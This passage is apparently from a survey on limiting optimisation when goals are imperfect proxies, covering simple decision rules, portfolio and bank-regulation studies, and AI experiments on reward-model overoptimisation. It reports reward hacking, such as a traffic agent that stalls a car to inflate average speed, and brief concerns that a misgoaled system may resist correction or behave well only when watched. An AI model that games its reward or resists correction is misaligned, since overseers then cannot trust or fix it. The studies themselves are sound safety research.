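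A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share the same value, though knowing one group's value still gives no information about another's. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. That is reasonable for narrow groups, but if a group is so broad that a capable agent can almost always reach it, such as every outcome in which the grid keeps working safely, p is close to 1 and the minimum falls to about 4 bits. The result shows that a goal can be very hard to specify when people can't generalise about what they want, but not how far that is true of real goals.

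Their third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' law, concerns systems that optimise less. These systems start from the policies that look best to someone with no information and apply a KL penalty. However little information the designer can supply, some combination of proxy and optimisation pressure gives a better result on average than contemporary value. The theorem requires only that some of the starting policies are sometimes truly better than others.

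The covariance calculation for the hospital makes this result unsurprising. Suppose two policies look equally good, but one is worth 0.6 and the other 0.4. A hint about which is better contains only about 0.03 bits if it is right 60 percent of the time. Someone who chooses at random gets 0.5 on average, and someone who follows the hint 73 percent of the time gets about 0.509, so even a slightly informative proxy gives a small benefit. A designer can't use the theorem to find such a proxy, or to work out how much pressure to apply or how large the benefit will be.

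### A limit when nobody knows the breaking point

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that AI developers need a fixed limit because they can't know in advance where optimisation becomes harmful. Their argument has five steps:

1. Training never produces a system that fully achieves its stated objective, because data, computing power and model size are all finite.
2. The stated objective is itself only a proxy for what the developers want.
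3. Under strong optimisation, such gaps can make the result worse, depending on the tails of the error and the goal.
4. Nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can measure those tails or find the breaking point beforehand.
5. A capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to resist correction, so passing the breaking point could lead to a permanent loss of control.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but they don't establish that the gaps are dangerous. Under the 2e bound, maximising a proxy does little harm if its errors are small everywhere. Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't tell harmless gaps from harmful ones. They consider harmful gaps a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because its behaviour can go wrong in many ways that the proxy doesn't cover. But the tail theorems hold only for particular distributions, and optimising is worse than not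 optimising only if the errors favour bad options. The light tails that Kwa and colleagues found in reward models are also evidence against treating harm as the default, though the same may not be true of much stronger systems.

The fourth step creates a difficulty for the conclusion. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early to leave a safety margin, or restricting a model's capacity. But a safety margin is measured from the breaking point, and if nobody has any idea where that is, any fixed limit could be too high or needlessly low.

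A developer who has at least a rough idea can calculate a limit. Suppose that optimisation can be set anywhere from 0 to 100 and that every breaking point in that range is equally likely. A setting of x is worth x if it is below the breaking point and costs L if it is above. Its expected value is

x(1 − x/100) − Lx/100,

which is highest at x = (100 − L)/2, or at zero if L is more than 100. If passing the breaking point costs 20, the best setting is 40. If it costs 80, the best setting is 10, and if it costs 100 or more, the developer shouldn't optimise at all. An irreversible disaster can therefore justify a very low limit, and a careful maximiser would choose that limit without any separate principle of restraint. The figure depends on the cost of disaster and the likely position of the breaking point, and Maier and colleagues estimate neither.

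Developers could also increase optimisation in stages and check the true result after each one. Marklund and colleagues favour a related approach, in which the system asks about outcomes it is unsure of and people keep correcting the proxy as they see what the system does. This could preserve more of the benefit than a fixed limit. It works if the first harm is small enough to repair and the system accepts correction. If the first sign of trouble is a permanent loss, or if the system behaves well only while people are checking, a limit set beforehand may be the only protection that takes effect in time.

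## Tests of simple rules against full calculation

A calculation that fits past cases closely can still predict new ones badly. To test whether simpler rules predict better, researchers fit several decision rules to one part of a data set and compare their errors on the rest. In some of these tests, rules that ignore most of the information make fewer errors than rules that use all of it. Psychologists call this a less-is-more effect. The usual cause is too little data, so the effect can occur even when the goal is right and computing power is unlimited.

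### Bias and variance

Suppose the true value of a quantity is 1, and a single observation of it has an error that averages zero and has a variance of 4. Someone who trusts the observation has an average squared error of 4. Someone who ignores it and always guesses 0 is wrong by exactly 1 every time, so their average squared error is only 1. The formula behind this is

average squared error = bias² + variance.

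Bias is the gap between the average estimate and the truth, and variance measures how much the estimate changes from one sample to the next. The observation has no bias and a variance of 4, while the guess has a bias of 1 and no variance. (Anyone predicting a new observation also faces random noise, which no method can remove.)

The guess loses its advantage once there are more than four observations, because the average of n observations has a variance of 4/n. The guess also depends on the true value being close to 0. If the true value were 10, guessing 0 would give a squared error of 100, against 4 for the single observation.

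A mixture of the two has a lower average squared error than either. Multiplying the observation by 0.2 gives an average squared error of 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8. This is the shrinkage of estimates described earlier.

The valley authority could have ignored its river record and treated wet and dry decades as equally likely. The dam would then have been worth 80 million and the small plant 95 million, so the authority would have built the plant, which was the better choice at the true odds. But if the true chance of wet decades had been 90 percent, the same rule would have cost it 29 million.

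Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, illustrate the trade-off with a year of London temperatures. The true curve in their example is a cubic, and the forecaster sees only 30 noisy observations of it. A degree-ten curve fits those observations more closely than a quadratic does and, unlike the quadratic, could in principle match the true curve exactly. But it predicts the whole year worse than the quadratic because it bends to follow the noise, and a cubic predicts the year better than either.

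### One reason against many

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested a rule called Take The Best on 20 prediction problems. They describe the test, with three colleagues, in *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008). Each problem was to say which of two things had more of something, such as which of two houses sold for more. Take The Best works as follows:

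1. Rank the available cues by how often each has pointed to the right answer in past pairs that it could tell apart.
2. Check the top cue. If it favours one of the two, choose that one and stop.
3. If it doesn't, go to the next cue, and guess if no cues are left.

One problem was to predict which of two American cities had the higher rate of homelessness. The top cue was rent control, which pointed to the right city 90 percent of the time when only one of the pair had it. Los Angeles had rent control and New Orleans didn't, so the rule correctly picked Los Angeles. It also picked New York over Chicago for the same reason, and was wrong. Los Angeles and New York both had rent control, so the rule went through six cues before it found a difference.

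Take The Best competed against methods that used every cue. Multiple regression weights each cue to fit the known cases as closely as possible, and a simpler method counts the cues in favour of each option. The data sets contained 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues. In the homelessness problem, the researchers fitted the rules to a random half of the cities and tested them on the other half. Regression fitted the known cases best, but on new cases across all 20 problems, Take The Best was right 71 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for counting and 68 percent for regression, even though it looked up fewer than a third of the cues.

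Take The Best's lead over regression was small, at two or three percentage points. In a later test on the same 20 problems, a Bayesian network that estimated how the cues depended on one another predicted slightly better than Take The Best, by up to three percentage points on average, but it took days of computing. The results show that one good reason can beat a regression fitted to a small sample, but not that it beats every fuller calculation.

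Gigerenzer and colleagues also tested where the advantage comes from, using 83 German cities and nine cues to their population. Take The Best ranks each cue separately and ignores any overlap between cues. The researchers searched every possible ranking for the one that worked best on half of the cities. On the other half, that ranking did worse than Take The Best's, because it had fitted chance patterns in the first half.

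Take The Best does well under some conditions regardless of luck. If the right weights for the cues are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, each cue outweighs all the later ones combined. Later cues then can't overturn an earlier one, and no weighted sum can beat Take The Best. Four of the 20 problems had this structure. Where many weak cues are available, counting them works better than Take The Best, because the other cues can correct the top cue's mistakes.

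These tests give every mistake the same weight. They penalize confusing two cities with nearly equal homelessness as much as confusing the best with the worst, and no mistake causes anyone a permanent loss.

### Computing limits as a cost

Saving effort can't explain why Take The Best predicted better, because a computer can run a regression on six cues almost instantly. Bounded optimality deals with the separate case in which computing time is scarce. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian gave it a precise definition in 1995. For a machine M and an environment E, they look for the program l, among all those that M can run, with the highest value

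V(l, M, E),

where V is the expected utility of what the machine does when it runs that program. The time spent thinking lowers V if the world changes in the meantime. In an example from Edge, deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is of little use if the decision takes more than a few seconds.

Suppose a braking system has two seconds to act and its designers can choose between three programs.

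| Program | Right decisions, given enough time | Time on a slow computer | Time on a computer five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 90% | 0.5 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Moderate | 95% | 1.5 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Full | 99% | 5 seconds | 1 second |

The moderate program is best on the slow computer, and the full one is best on the fast computer. The designers therefore do four percentage points worse with the slow computer. More generally, if a new machine can do everything the old one could, the designers can keep their old program, so the best achievable V can't fall. Under this definition, a limit on computing can never help, and a designer accepts it because removing it would be expensive or impossible.

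That conclusion assumes that V measures what people really want. If V were flawed, like the hospital's waiting-list score, limiting the machine could protect people. The designers also have to know enough about the environment to tell which program is best in it. Choosing how hard to search for that program brings back the regress of deciding how much to decide.

### A satisficing rule with the wrong standard

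Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, examined a satisficing rule in simulations where a chooser repeatedly picks one of several options and gets a reward or nothing. The chooser has a standard S for the average reward. For each option, the rule calculates

share of past tries spent on it × (its average reward so far − S),

and the chooser takes the option with the highest result. If some option meets the standard, the rule favours it, especially if it has a long record. If none does, the rule favours options with few tries, which keeps the chooser exploring.

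Suppose one option pays off 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent. With a standard of 50 percent, only the better option meets it, so satisficing and maximising lead to the same choice. An earlier proof shows that, with a standard halfway between the two best options, the total loss compared with always choosing the best stays finite. But setting that standard requires knowing roughly how good the two best options are, which is what the chooser is trying to find out.

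If the standard is 30 percent, both options meet it, and a chooser who happens to start with the worse one may never leave it. If the standard is 80 percent, neither option meets it, and the chooser never stops exploring. Under the rule's formula, the better option then ends up with two thirds of the tries and the worse one with a third, so the chooser keeps losing about 0.07 rewards per try. Shinriki and colleagues reduced this loss in their simulations by adjusting the standard as evidence came in, though they did not set out to show that satisficing was superior. Their work suggests that a satisficer needs to learn where to set the standard, much as Simon's house seller did. Learning was safe in their simulations because a bad try lost one reward and left every option open.

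### Dividing money equally

In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to find the portfolio with the best balance between average return and volatility, meaning how much the return fluctuates. His method requires the average return and volatility of every asset, and a measure of how each pair moves together. That means 350 estimates for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. The 1/N rule, under which an investor puts an equal share into each of N assets, requires none of these estimates.

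DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared equal division (1/N) with 14 optimising models on seven sets of real returns. They used each model to choose portfolios from past returns, then tested those portfolios on the returns that followed. The three measures were the Sharpe ratio (average return above that of a safe investment, divided by volatility), the safe return that an investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio, and the amount of trading required. None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal division on any of these measures.

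DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, an earlier draft of the paper, show how a small error can ruin the optimisation. Two assets both return 8 percent a year on average, with a volatility of 20 percent and a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. Now suppose the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9 percent. With equal volatilities, Markowitz's formula makes the holdings proportional to

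9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91.

Rescaled to add up to 100 percent, these become 635 percent and −535 percent. The investor borrows and sells the second asset to buy more of the first. They expect to earn about 14.4 percent a year, but the true average return is still 8 percent, and volatility has risen from 20 to about 26 percent.

The portfolio could also ruin the investor, who would lose everything if the first asset fell by 16 percent while the second stayed the same. This is almost impossible under the model, because the two assets nearly always move together, so the investor's survival depends on the estimated correlation being right.

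Correcting the estimates helps less than one might expect. If the investor removed nine tenths of the estimated difference, lowering the first asset's estimate to 8.1 percent, the formula would still recommend holding 112 percent in the first asset and −12 percent in the second. A ban on negative holdings would put everything into the first asset. That portfolio would have a volatility of 20 percent and be almost as good as the ideal one. In the draft's results, models with such a ban did much better than unrestricted models that tried to allow for errors in the estimates. The model with the best Sharpe ratios banned negative holdings and ignored average returns, but its lead over 1/N was not statistically significant in any data set.

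Using US stock market figures, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that optimisation would need around 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Investors typically use five or ten years of data. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, quotes a popular version of the result, that investors can start optimising in the year 2500, but warns that the research behind it is less clear-cut.

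Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington argued in 2010 that equal division had looked better than optimisation only because the optimising models took their expected returns from short, recent samples. In their tests, optimised portfolios usually did better than equal division when the expected returns came from much longer samples or from simple but plausible assumptions.

The two sides agree more than they seem to. DeMiguel and colleagues also found that errors in estimating average returns caused most of the formula's poor performance, and they presented 1/N as a benchmark, not as advice. In the example with two assets, an investor with no good reason to expect different returns could enter 8 percent for both, and the formula would put half the money in each. The two sides still disagree about whether investors can choose sensible inputs in advance. An assumption may look plausible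 to someone testing it on past data partly because they know how that period turned out.

Equal division also limits some permanent losses. With 25 assets, the collapse of any one costs an investor 4 percent of their money. But the rule gives as much to a fraudulent company as to a sound one, and it doesn't protect an investor whose assets all fall together. The comparison with the 14 models didn't measure these effects because it dealt with performance over the whole period.

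### Predicting which banks would fail

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that can absorb losses before the bank becomes unable to pay its debts. Regulators measure it in two main ways. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets. The risk-weighted ratio also divides capital by assets, but counts assets that regulators consider safe at less than their full value. Under the 1988 international rules, known as Basel I, mortgages counted at half their value and company loans at full value. A bank with 100 million in mortgages and 4 million in capital therefore had a risk-weighted ratio of 8 percent, the same as a bank with 100 million in company loans and 8 million in capital. Losses of 5 million would bankrupt only the mortgage bank, a difference that shows in the two banks' leverage ratios of 4 percent and 8 percent.

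*The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a Bank of England speech, compared risk-weighted capital ratios with leverage ratios at about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. In the financial crisis that followed, 37 of these banks failed or needed government intervention. Their risk-weighted ratios before the crisis did not differ significantly from those of the survivors, but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

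In a sample of 8,500 mostly small American banks, of which 442 failed, the risk-weighted ratio instead predicted failure, while the leverage ratio was not significant. Haldane and Madouros offered two explanations. Small banks' risks may be easier to measure, so weighting them works. Or, because American regulators already limited leverage, the banks may have adapted by choosing riskier assets instead of borrowing more. If so, the leverage ratio had become a less useful warning because regulators relied on it, an example of Goodhart's law.

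They then tested a model that combined five standard types of indicator, such as earnings and liquidity. When fitted to random samples of 100 banks, it predicted failures among other banks worse than each indicator did alone, and worse than giving every bank the same chance of failure. A sample of 100 would contain only about five failures, far too few to estimate so many weights. With samples of 1,000, the model did better than giving every bank the same chance, but still worse than a single measure of liquidity. That measure was one of five candidates, and an analyst who had to choose one beforehand might have picked another.

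The constant also shows how average accuracy can mislead. Giving every bank a 5 percent chance of failure may have a smaller average error than an unreliable model, but it doesn't help a supervisor decide which banks to inspect. A supervisor who predicted that none of the 8,500 banks would fail would be right about 95 percent of them but miss all 442 failures. If missing a failure costs 100 times as much as an unnecessary inspection, a rule that catches 200 failures and wrongly flags 2,000 sound banks is better than flagging none, even though it is right less often.

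Aikman and colleagues, several of whom worked at the Bank of England, later studied 116 large banks in 25 countries. Of these banks, 42 failed between 2007 and 2009. They compared 11 indicators and again found that simple ones, such as the leverage ratio, often predicted failure better than complex ones. They also tried "fast-and-frugal" trees, which ask a few yes-or-no questions in order and can classify a bank after any of them. The trees predicted failure about as well as regressions that used more information, and were easier to explain.

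This research comes closer than the other tests to measuring irreversible loss, because better predictions usually can't restore a bank after it fails. It still has serious limits as evidence. All the large banks went through the same crisis, so the 42 failures amount to far fewer than 42 independent tests. Governments rescued many of the banks, and researchers had to judge which rescues counted as failures. The speech drew on early results from the same research, so the later paper doesn't confirm it independently. Aikman and colleagues point out that the banks in their data still reported their risk-weighted ratios under Basel I. The complex measure therefore used only a few categories of risk, so its poor performance is weak evidence about the elaborate models that banks introduced later.

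Other researchers have found exceptions. Yang (2016), in *Predicting bank failures*, studied 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the predictive power of the capital ratios differed between banks. *Predicting bank distress in the UK with machine learning* compared methods on confidential regulatory data from 2006 to 2012. The most accurate was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It also did best when the researchers varied how heavily they weighted missing a troubled bank relative to raising a false alarm. Averaging reduces variance, so a complex method can still be stable. However, the researchers based their measure of distress on supervisors' assessments, so the forest may partly have learned to predict what supervisors would think.

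### How much capital a bank should hold

Aikman and colleagues also simulated three ways of setting the capital that banks must keep against company loans. Basel I requires £8 for every £100 lent, whatever the borrower. The "standardised" approach in its successor, Basel II, varies the amount with the borrower's credit rating, from £1.60 to £12. A more complex approach uses a bank's own estimates of how likely its borrowers are to default, and sets capital at a level that losses should exceed only once in 1,000 years.

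The researchers built artificial histories by joining random ten-year blocks of real default rates from 1920 to 2011. At each point, the complex approach estimated the chance of default from the previous five years. The table shows how often losses exceeded capital.

| Loans | Complex approach | Basel II standardised | Basel I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole portfolio | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Rated B (risky) | 1.9% | 0% | 1.2% |
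| Rated CCC-C (riskiest) | 6.4% | 18.7% | 30% |

For the whole portfolio, the complex approach failed ten times as often as intended. After a few calm years, the last crisis dropped out of the data and the required capital fell, leaving the bank exposed to the next crisis. The complex approach also required only about two thirds as much capital as the simple rules, so some of their success came from holding more in reserve rather than from calculating less. But the standardised approach still did better when the researchers adjusted it to require the same average capital as the complex one.

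For the riskiest loans, the simple rules failed far more often. They required too little capital because they treated these loans like other risky ones. The complex approach accounted for how often such borrowers default and required two to three times as much capital.

Two changes made the complex approach much safer. With about 20 years of data instead of five, it came close to its target of one failure in 1,000 years, though old data can mislead if the economy has changed. The other was a floor that kept the estimated chance of default from falling below half its historical average. With this floor, losses never exceeded capital on loans rated from AA to B, and the bank generally needed less capital than under the standardised approach. On the riskiest loans, the floor cut the number of failures by about a third. A regulator who wants protection at the lowest cost therefore has a reason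 to keep the calculation and limit how low its estimates can go, though the simulation did not include attempts by banks to manipulate their own models.

### Dangers that a simple rule misses

A rule that stops early leaves out the evidence further down its list. Aikman and colleagues describe a decision tree that helps doctors decide which patients with suspected heart trouble need intensive care. The doctor first checks the electrocardiogram for a particular change and, if it is there, sends the patient straight to intensive care. If it isn't, the doctor checks whether chest pain is the main symptom. Patients with a different main symptom go to an ordinary ward without being checked for the other symptoms on the list. The tree can assign patients more accurately than a regression that uses all the information. But someone whose heart attack mainly causes breathlessness could go to the wrong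 ward however many other warning signs they had. A doctor who cared most about avoiding deaths could add another question that leads to intensive care, but this would fill more beds with people who don't need them.

A rule that checks risks one at a time misses dangers that arise only in combination. It will approve two medicines that are safe separately but fatal together. It will also approve a bank with both low capital and unstable funding if the bank could survive either one alone. Regression misses such combinations too unless the analyst includes them, and estimating their effects from past cases takes a lot of data.

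People who understand a mechanism may not need many past cases to predict its effects. No large asteroid has struck a city in recorded history, so a simple rule based on experience would put the danger close to zero every year. But astronomers who measure an asteroid's position precisely can calculate its orbit from known laws and find that it will hit the Earth. The argument from variance is no reason for them to calculate less, because they are not estimating hundreds of weights from a small sample.

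## Experiments that vary optimisation in learning systems

AI researchers can train the same system many times and change only the optimisation pressure, whereas nobody can rerun a banking crisis with different capital rules. In many experiments, the researchers also construct the true goal themselves, so they can record both the proxy score and the true score.

If the true score falls, the researchers can go back to an earlier copy of the model or draw fewer samples, so these experiments test irreversible error only indirectly. The researchers usually find the best level of optimisation by going past it, which is too dangerous when the first overshoot causes permanent harm.

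### The rise and fall of the true score

Later experiments followed the design of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they replaced human judges with a reward model that had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 comparisons between answers made by the large model. They then optimised a language model to score highly on each small reward model, and scored the results with the large one.

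The true score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and R the gain in true score, in standard deviations. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

α sets how much the true score rises per unit of distance, and β sets how quickly that rate falls. With best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is β times that distance.

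The table uses invented values, with α at 1 for both proxies. The KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

| Samples (n) | Distance (d) | Gain with a better proxy (β = 0.2) | Gain with a worse proxy (β = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

Stopping at 100 samples instead of 1,400 loses only 6 percent of the possible gain with the better proxy, but continuing to 1,400 with the worse proxy eliminates the gain. A limit of 12 samples is right for the worse proxy but loses a quarter of the possible gain with the better one.

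β fell steadily as the proxies got larger. More training data also raised the true score and weakened the decline, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on the true score as stopping early, and did not raise that score at any given distance from the starting model. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

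*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same decline, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4, in methods that train a language model directly on preference data without a separate reward model. The decline remained after correcting for answer length. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, but a simple parabola in d fitted them about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

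### Sudden failures in more capable systems

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that the true reward can fall abruptly as systems trained on a flawed proxy become more capable, which gives developers less warning than a gradual decline. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They then made the systems more capable, mainly by using larger networks. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those five it dropped suddenly at some network size.

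One traffic simulation used average speed as a proxy for the goal of short journeys. Small networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks kept it waiting on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars drive at 100 kilometres an hour while another waits on the ramp, but all 21 would drive at 90 if it merged. Keeping it on the ramp raises the average speed from 90 to about 95, but its passengers never arrive.

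Sudden drops weaken the case for increasing optimisation in stages and checking each result, because a small network's good behaviour may not show what a slightly larger one will do. The proxy and the true reward were also positively correlated in most of the simulations, so a developer who checked the correlation could have been falsely reassured.

Pan and colleagues tried to detect the failures by measuring how far each system's actions differed from those of a trusted system. They scored each detector by its chance of rating a bad system as more suspicious than a good one, so 50 percent is no better than guessing. One detector scored 88 percent on the COVID simulation but only 57 percent on one of the traffic proxies. Every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task.

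Limiting capability would also have generally lowered the true reward in one Riverraid experiment. The proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and generally earned more of both rewards. With another Riverraid proxy, the true reward did not decline as networks grew, but it did when the researchers trained the system for longer. A proxy that is safe under one kind of extra optimisation may therefore fail under another.

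Whether the insulin system failed depends on whose goal is used to judge it. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues defined the true goal as minimising a poorer patient's expected costs, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. A patient who cared only about health would have considered the same result an improvement.

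### Penalties on departing from a base policy

Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), looked for a better way to measure how far a system departs from its base policy, meaning its ordinary behaviour. The usual penalty compares the actions the new and base policies take in each situation. Theirs compares how often the two policies reach each situation, like the limit on states in the reservoir example.

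They also replaced KL divergence with χ² divergence,

χ² = Σ P(a)²/D(a) − 1,

where D(a) is the base probability of a and P(a) is its new probability. This reacts much more strongly to rare events. A policy that chooses from the top tenth of ordinary actions, as a quantilizer does, has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats and a χ² divergence of 9. One that takes a one-in-a-million action 10 percent of the time has a KL divergence of only 1.1 nats, but a χ² divergence of about 10,000.

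A limit on χ² divergence gives a guarantee for the true goal. Suppose that, under the base policy, the proxy and the goal both have an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of r. The goal then equals r times the proxy plus a remainder with a variance of 1 − r². A change of policy can lower the average of the remainder by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), so

average goal ≥ r × average proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²).

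When r is 0.9, a χ² divergence of 1 and a rise of 0.9 in the average proxy score mean that the goal improves by at least 0.37. With the same r, a divergence of 100 and a proxy rise of 3, the formula allows the goal to fall by as much as 1.7. Even a well-correlated proxy is therefore safe to optimise only up to a limit, and finding that limit requires knowing r.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in several simulations with exploitable rewards, including some from Pan and colleagues. In every simulation, penalising unusual situations led to a higher true reward than penalising unusual actions. The χ² penalty also often did better than the KL penalty, and its success depended less on the exact strength chosen. A developer can therefore get more benefit from the same proxy by using a better type of penalty rather than just a stronger one.

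### Sampling that holds back

A developer who uses best-of-n can optimise less by drawing fewer samples. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, by Hadi Khalaf and colleagues, examines another method, soft best-of-n. It draws n answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × score). If three answers score 1, 2 and 3 and λ is 1, their chances of being picked are 9, 24 and 67 percent. When λ is 0, the scores have no effect, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

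In a controlled test, the researchers generated 60,000 answers to one prompt with Pythia, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. They made the proxy match the true score except among the top 5 percent of answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true score. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with the best λ earned about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

Drawing n = 50 answers gives a 92 percent chance of including at least one from the faulty top 5 percent. Drawing only 14 would reduce that chance to about 50 percent. But if the proxy were accurate throughout, drawing 14 instead of 50 would lower the average percentile of the chosen answer from 98 to 93.

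Khalaf and colleagues also trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were noisy. Where the true score fell at high n, a well-chosen n or λ kept it at its peak. Where optimising the proxy always lowered the true score, the best λ was 0. Their tuning method needs true scores for a sample of answers, perhaps from a judge that is too expensive to use every time, so it can't help a developer who can't measure the true goal.

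The tuning method also relies on a theorem that the average true score changes direction at most once as n grows, whatever the answers' true scores. The theorem holds if the true score changes direction only once along the proxy ranking, but it doesn't hold in general. Suppose that answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy ranking have a true score of 1, as do those above the 99.9th, and that all others score 0. The average true score peaks at 0.61 when n is 3, falls to about 0.05 when n is 45, and then rises to 0.95 when n is 3,000. A developer who stopped at the first peak would miss more than a third of the achievable score.

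*From Curiosity to Caution* objects that Khalaf and colleagues' approach improves little on ordinary best-of-n, probably because best-of-n stays fairly close to the base model. Its KL divergence from the base model rises only from 3.6 nats at 100 samples to 8.2 nats at 10,000.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) introduces inference-time pessimism, a method that uses samples to apply a χ² penalty. With this penalty, the method multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to how far its score exceeds a cut-off, whereas under a KL penalty the factor grows exponentially with the score. Once there are enough samples to apply the χ² penalty accurately, drawing more doesn't increase the optimisation pressure.

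In tests with several language models on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the accuracy of the pessimistic method did not fall. Someone still has to choose the strength of the pessimistic method's penalty. These results therefore count against limiting the amount of calculation, but not against limiting how strongly a system favours high scores.

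Huang and colleagues also proved that any method will, in some case, fall short of the good answers by at least ε/(4√g), where g is the share of the base model's answers that are good and ε is the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers. If ε is 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, this minimum shortfall is 0.05 when one answer in 100 is good, and 0.5 when one in 10,000 is. Like a quantilizer, the method they studied works best when the base model already produces good answers reasonably often.

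### How more data moves the limit

The best limit on optimisation changes as the proxy improves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured this in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a reward model of 70 billion parameters as the true goal and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average true score that each proxy reached when used to select from any number of those answers.

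In their mathematical model, the true values of the answers follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of σ. If the developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K, the gain is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the chance that any given answer in the data is relevant to a new prompt. More optimisation raises this ceiling until K reaches the logarithm, after which only more data can raise it. With p at 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. A developer who collected the extra data but kept the old limit on K would give up about 27 percent of the new ceiling.

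The measured peaks grew roughly as the theory predicted. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation, while a straight line in M accounted for 57.1 percent. The logarithm without the square root fit almost as well, at 99.0 percent, but the square root fit better for the larger proxies. The pattern also held, a little less closely, when noise changed about a third of the labels.

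Because the KL divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n, this rule implies that a developer with twice as many comparisons can draw about twice as many samples. The proof doesn't determine how many samples to start with, though. With 300,000 comparisons and p at 1, it shows that a KL divergence of up to about 6.7 nats can be useful and that anything above 13.3 nats can't raise the ceiling. For best-of-n, these limits correspond to about 2,000 and 1.6 million samples.

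In the model, optimising past the limit isn't harmful if the proxy is as good as the data allow. Aouad and colleagues construct such a proxy by giving each answer its expected true value, as correct shrinkage does. The expected true score then levels off instead of falling. A developer with such a proxy would have no reason to keep slack against its errors. The declines in the experiments show that ordinary reward models are not this good.

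Developers can also update the proxy during training. Gao and colleagues calculated that training a new reward model at each of k equal stages would add βd ln k to the true score from reinforcement learning. With β at 0.2 and d at 2.5, four stages would add about 0.7 standard deviations. They did not test this prediction, and the calculation assumes the curve's coefficients stay the same at every stage.

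### Keeping a quantity within bounds

Restraint can also be part of the goal. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested language models on long tasks of this kind. Some required the model to keep one or more quantities close to a target, as a body regulates its temperature, so both too much and too little lowered the reward. Another concerned sustainability, and others required the model to balance several goals with diminishing returns. For example, if two goods are each worth the natural logarithm of their amount, 50 units of each are worth 7.8 in total, while 99 units of one and 1 of the other are worth 4.6.

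The models received their rewards in words after every step, and the rewards correctly reflected these limits. The models often began well, but some later kept increasing a quantity they should have held steady, or pursued one goal and neglected the rest. The failures followed regular patterns and began long before the record of earlier steps filled the models' context window, the amount of text they can take in at once.

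Including a limit in a language model's instructions and rewards therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will respect it. A short test could also miss the problem, since the models did well at first. The failures don't prove that the models were secretly maximising anything, because a model that merely repeated its recent moves could also push a quantity steadily upwards. In either case, a separate program that blocked any action above a set level would prevent the excess, provided its designer knew the right level.

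### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

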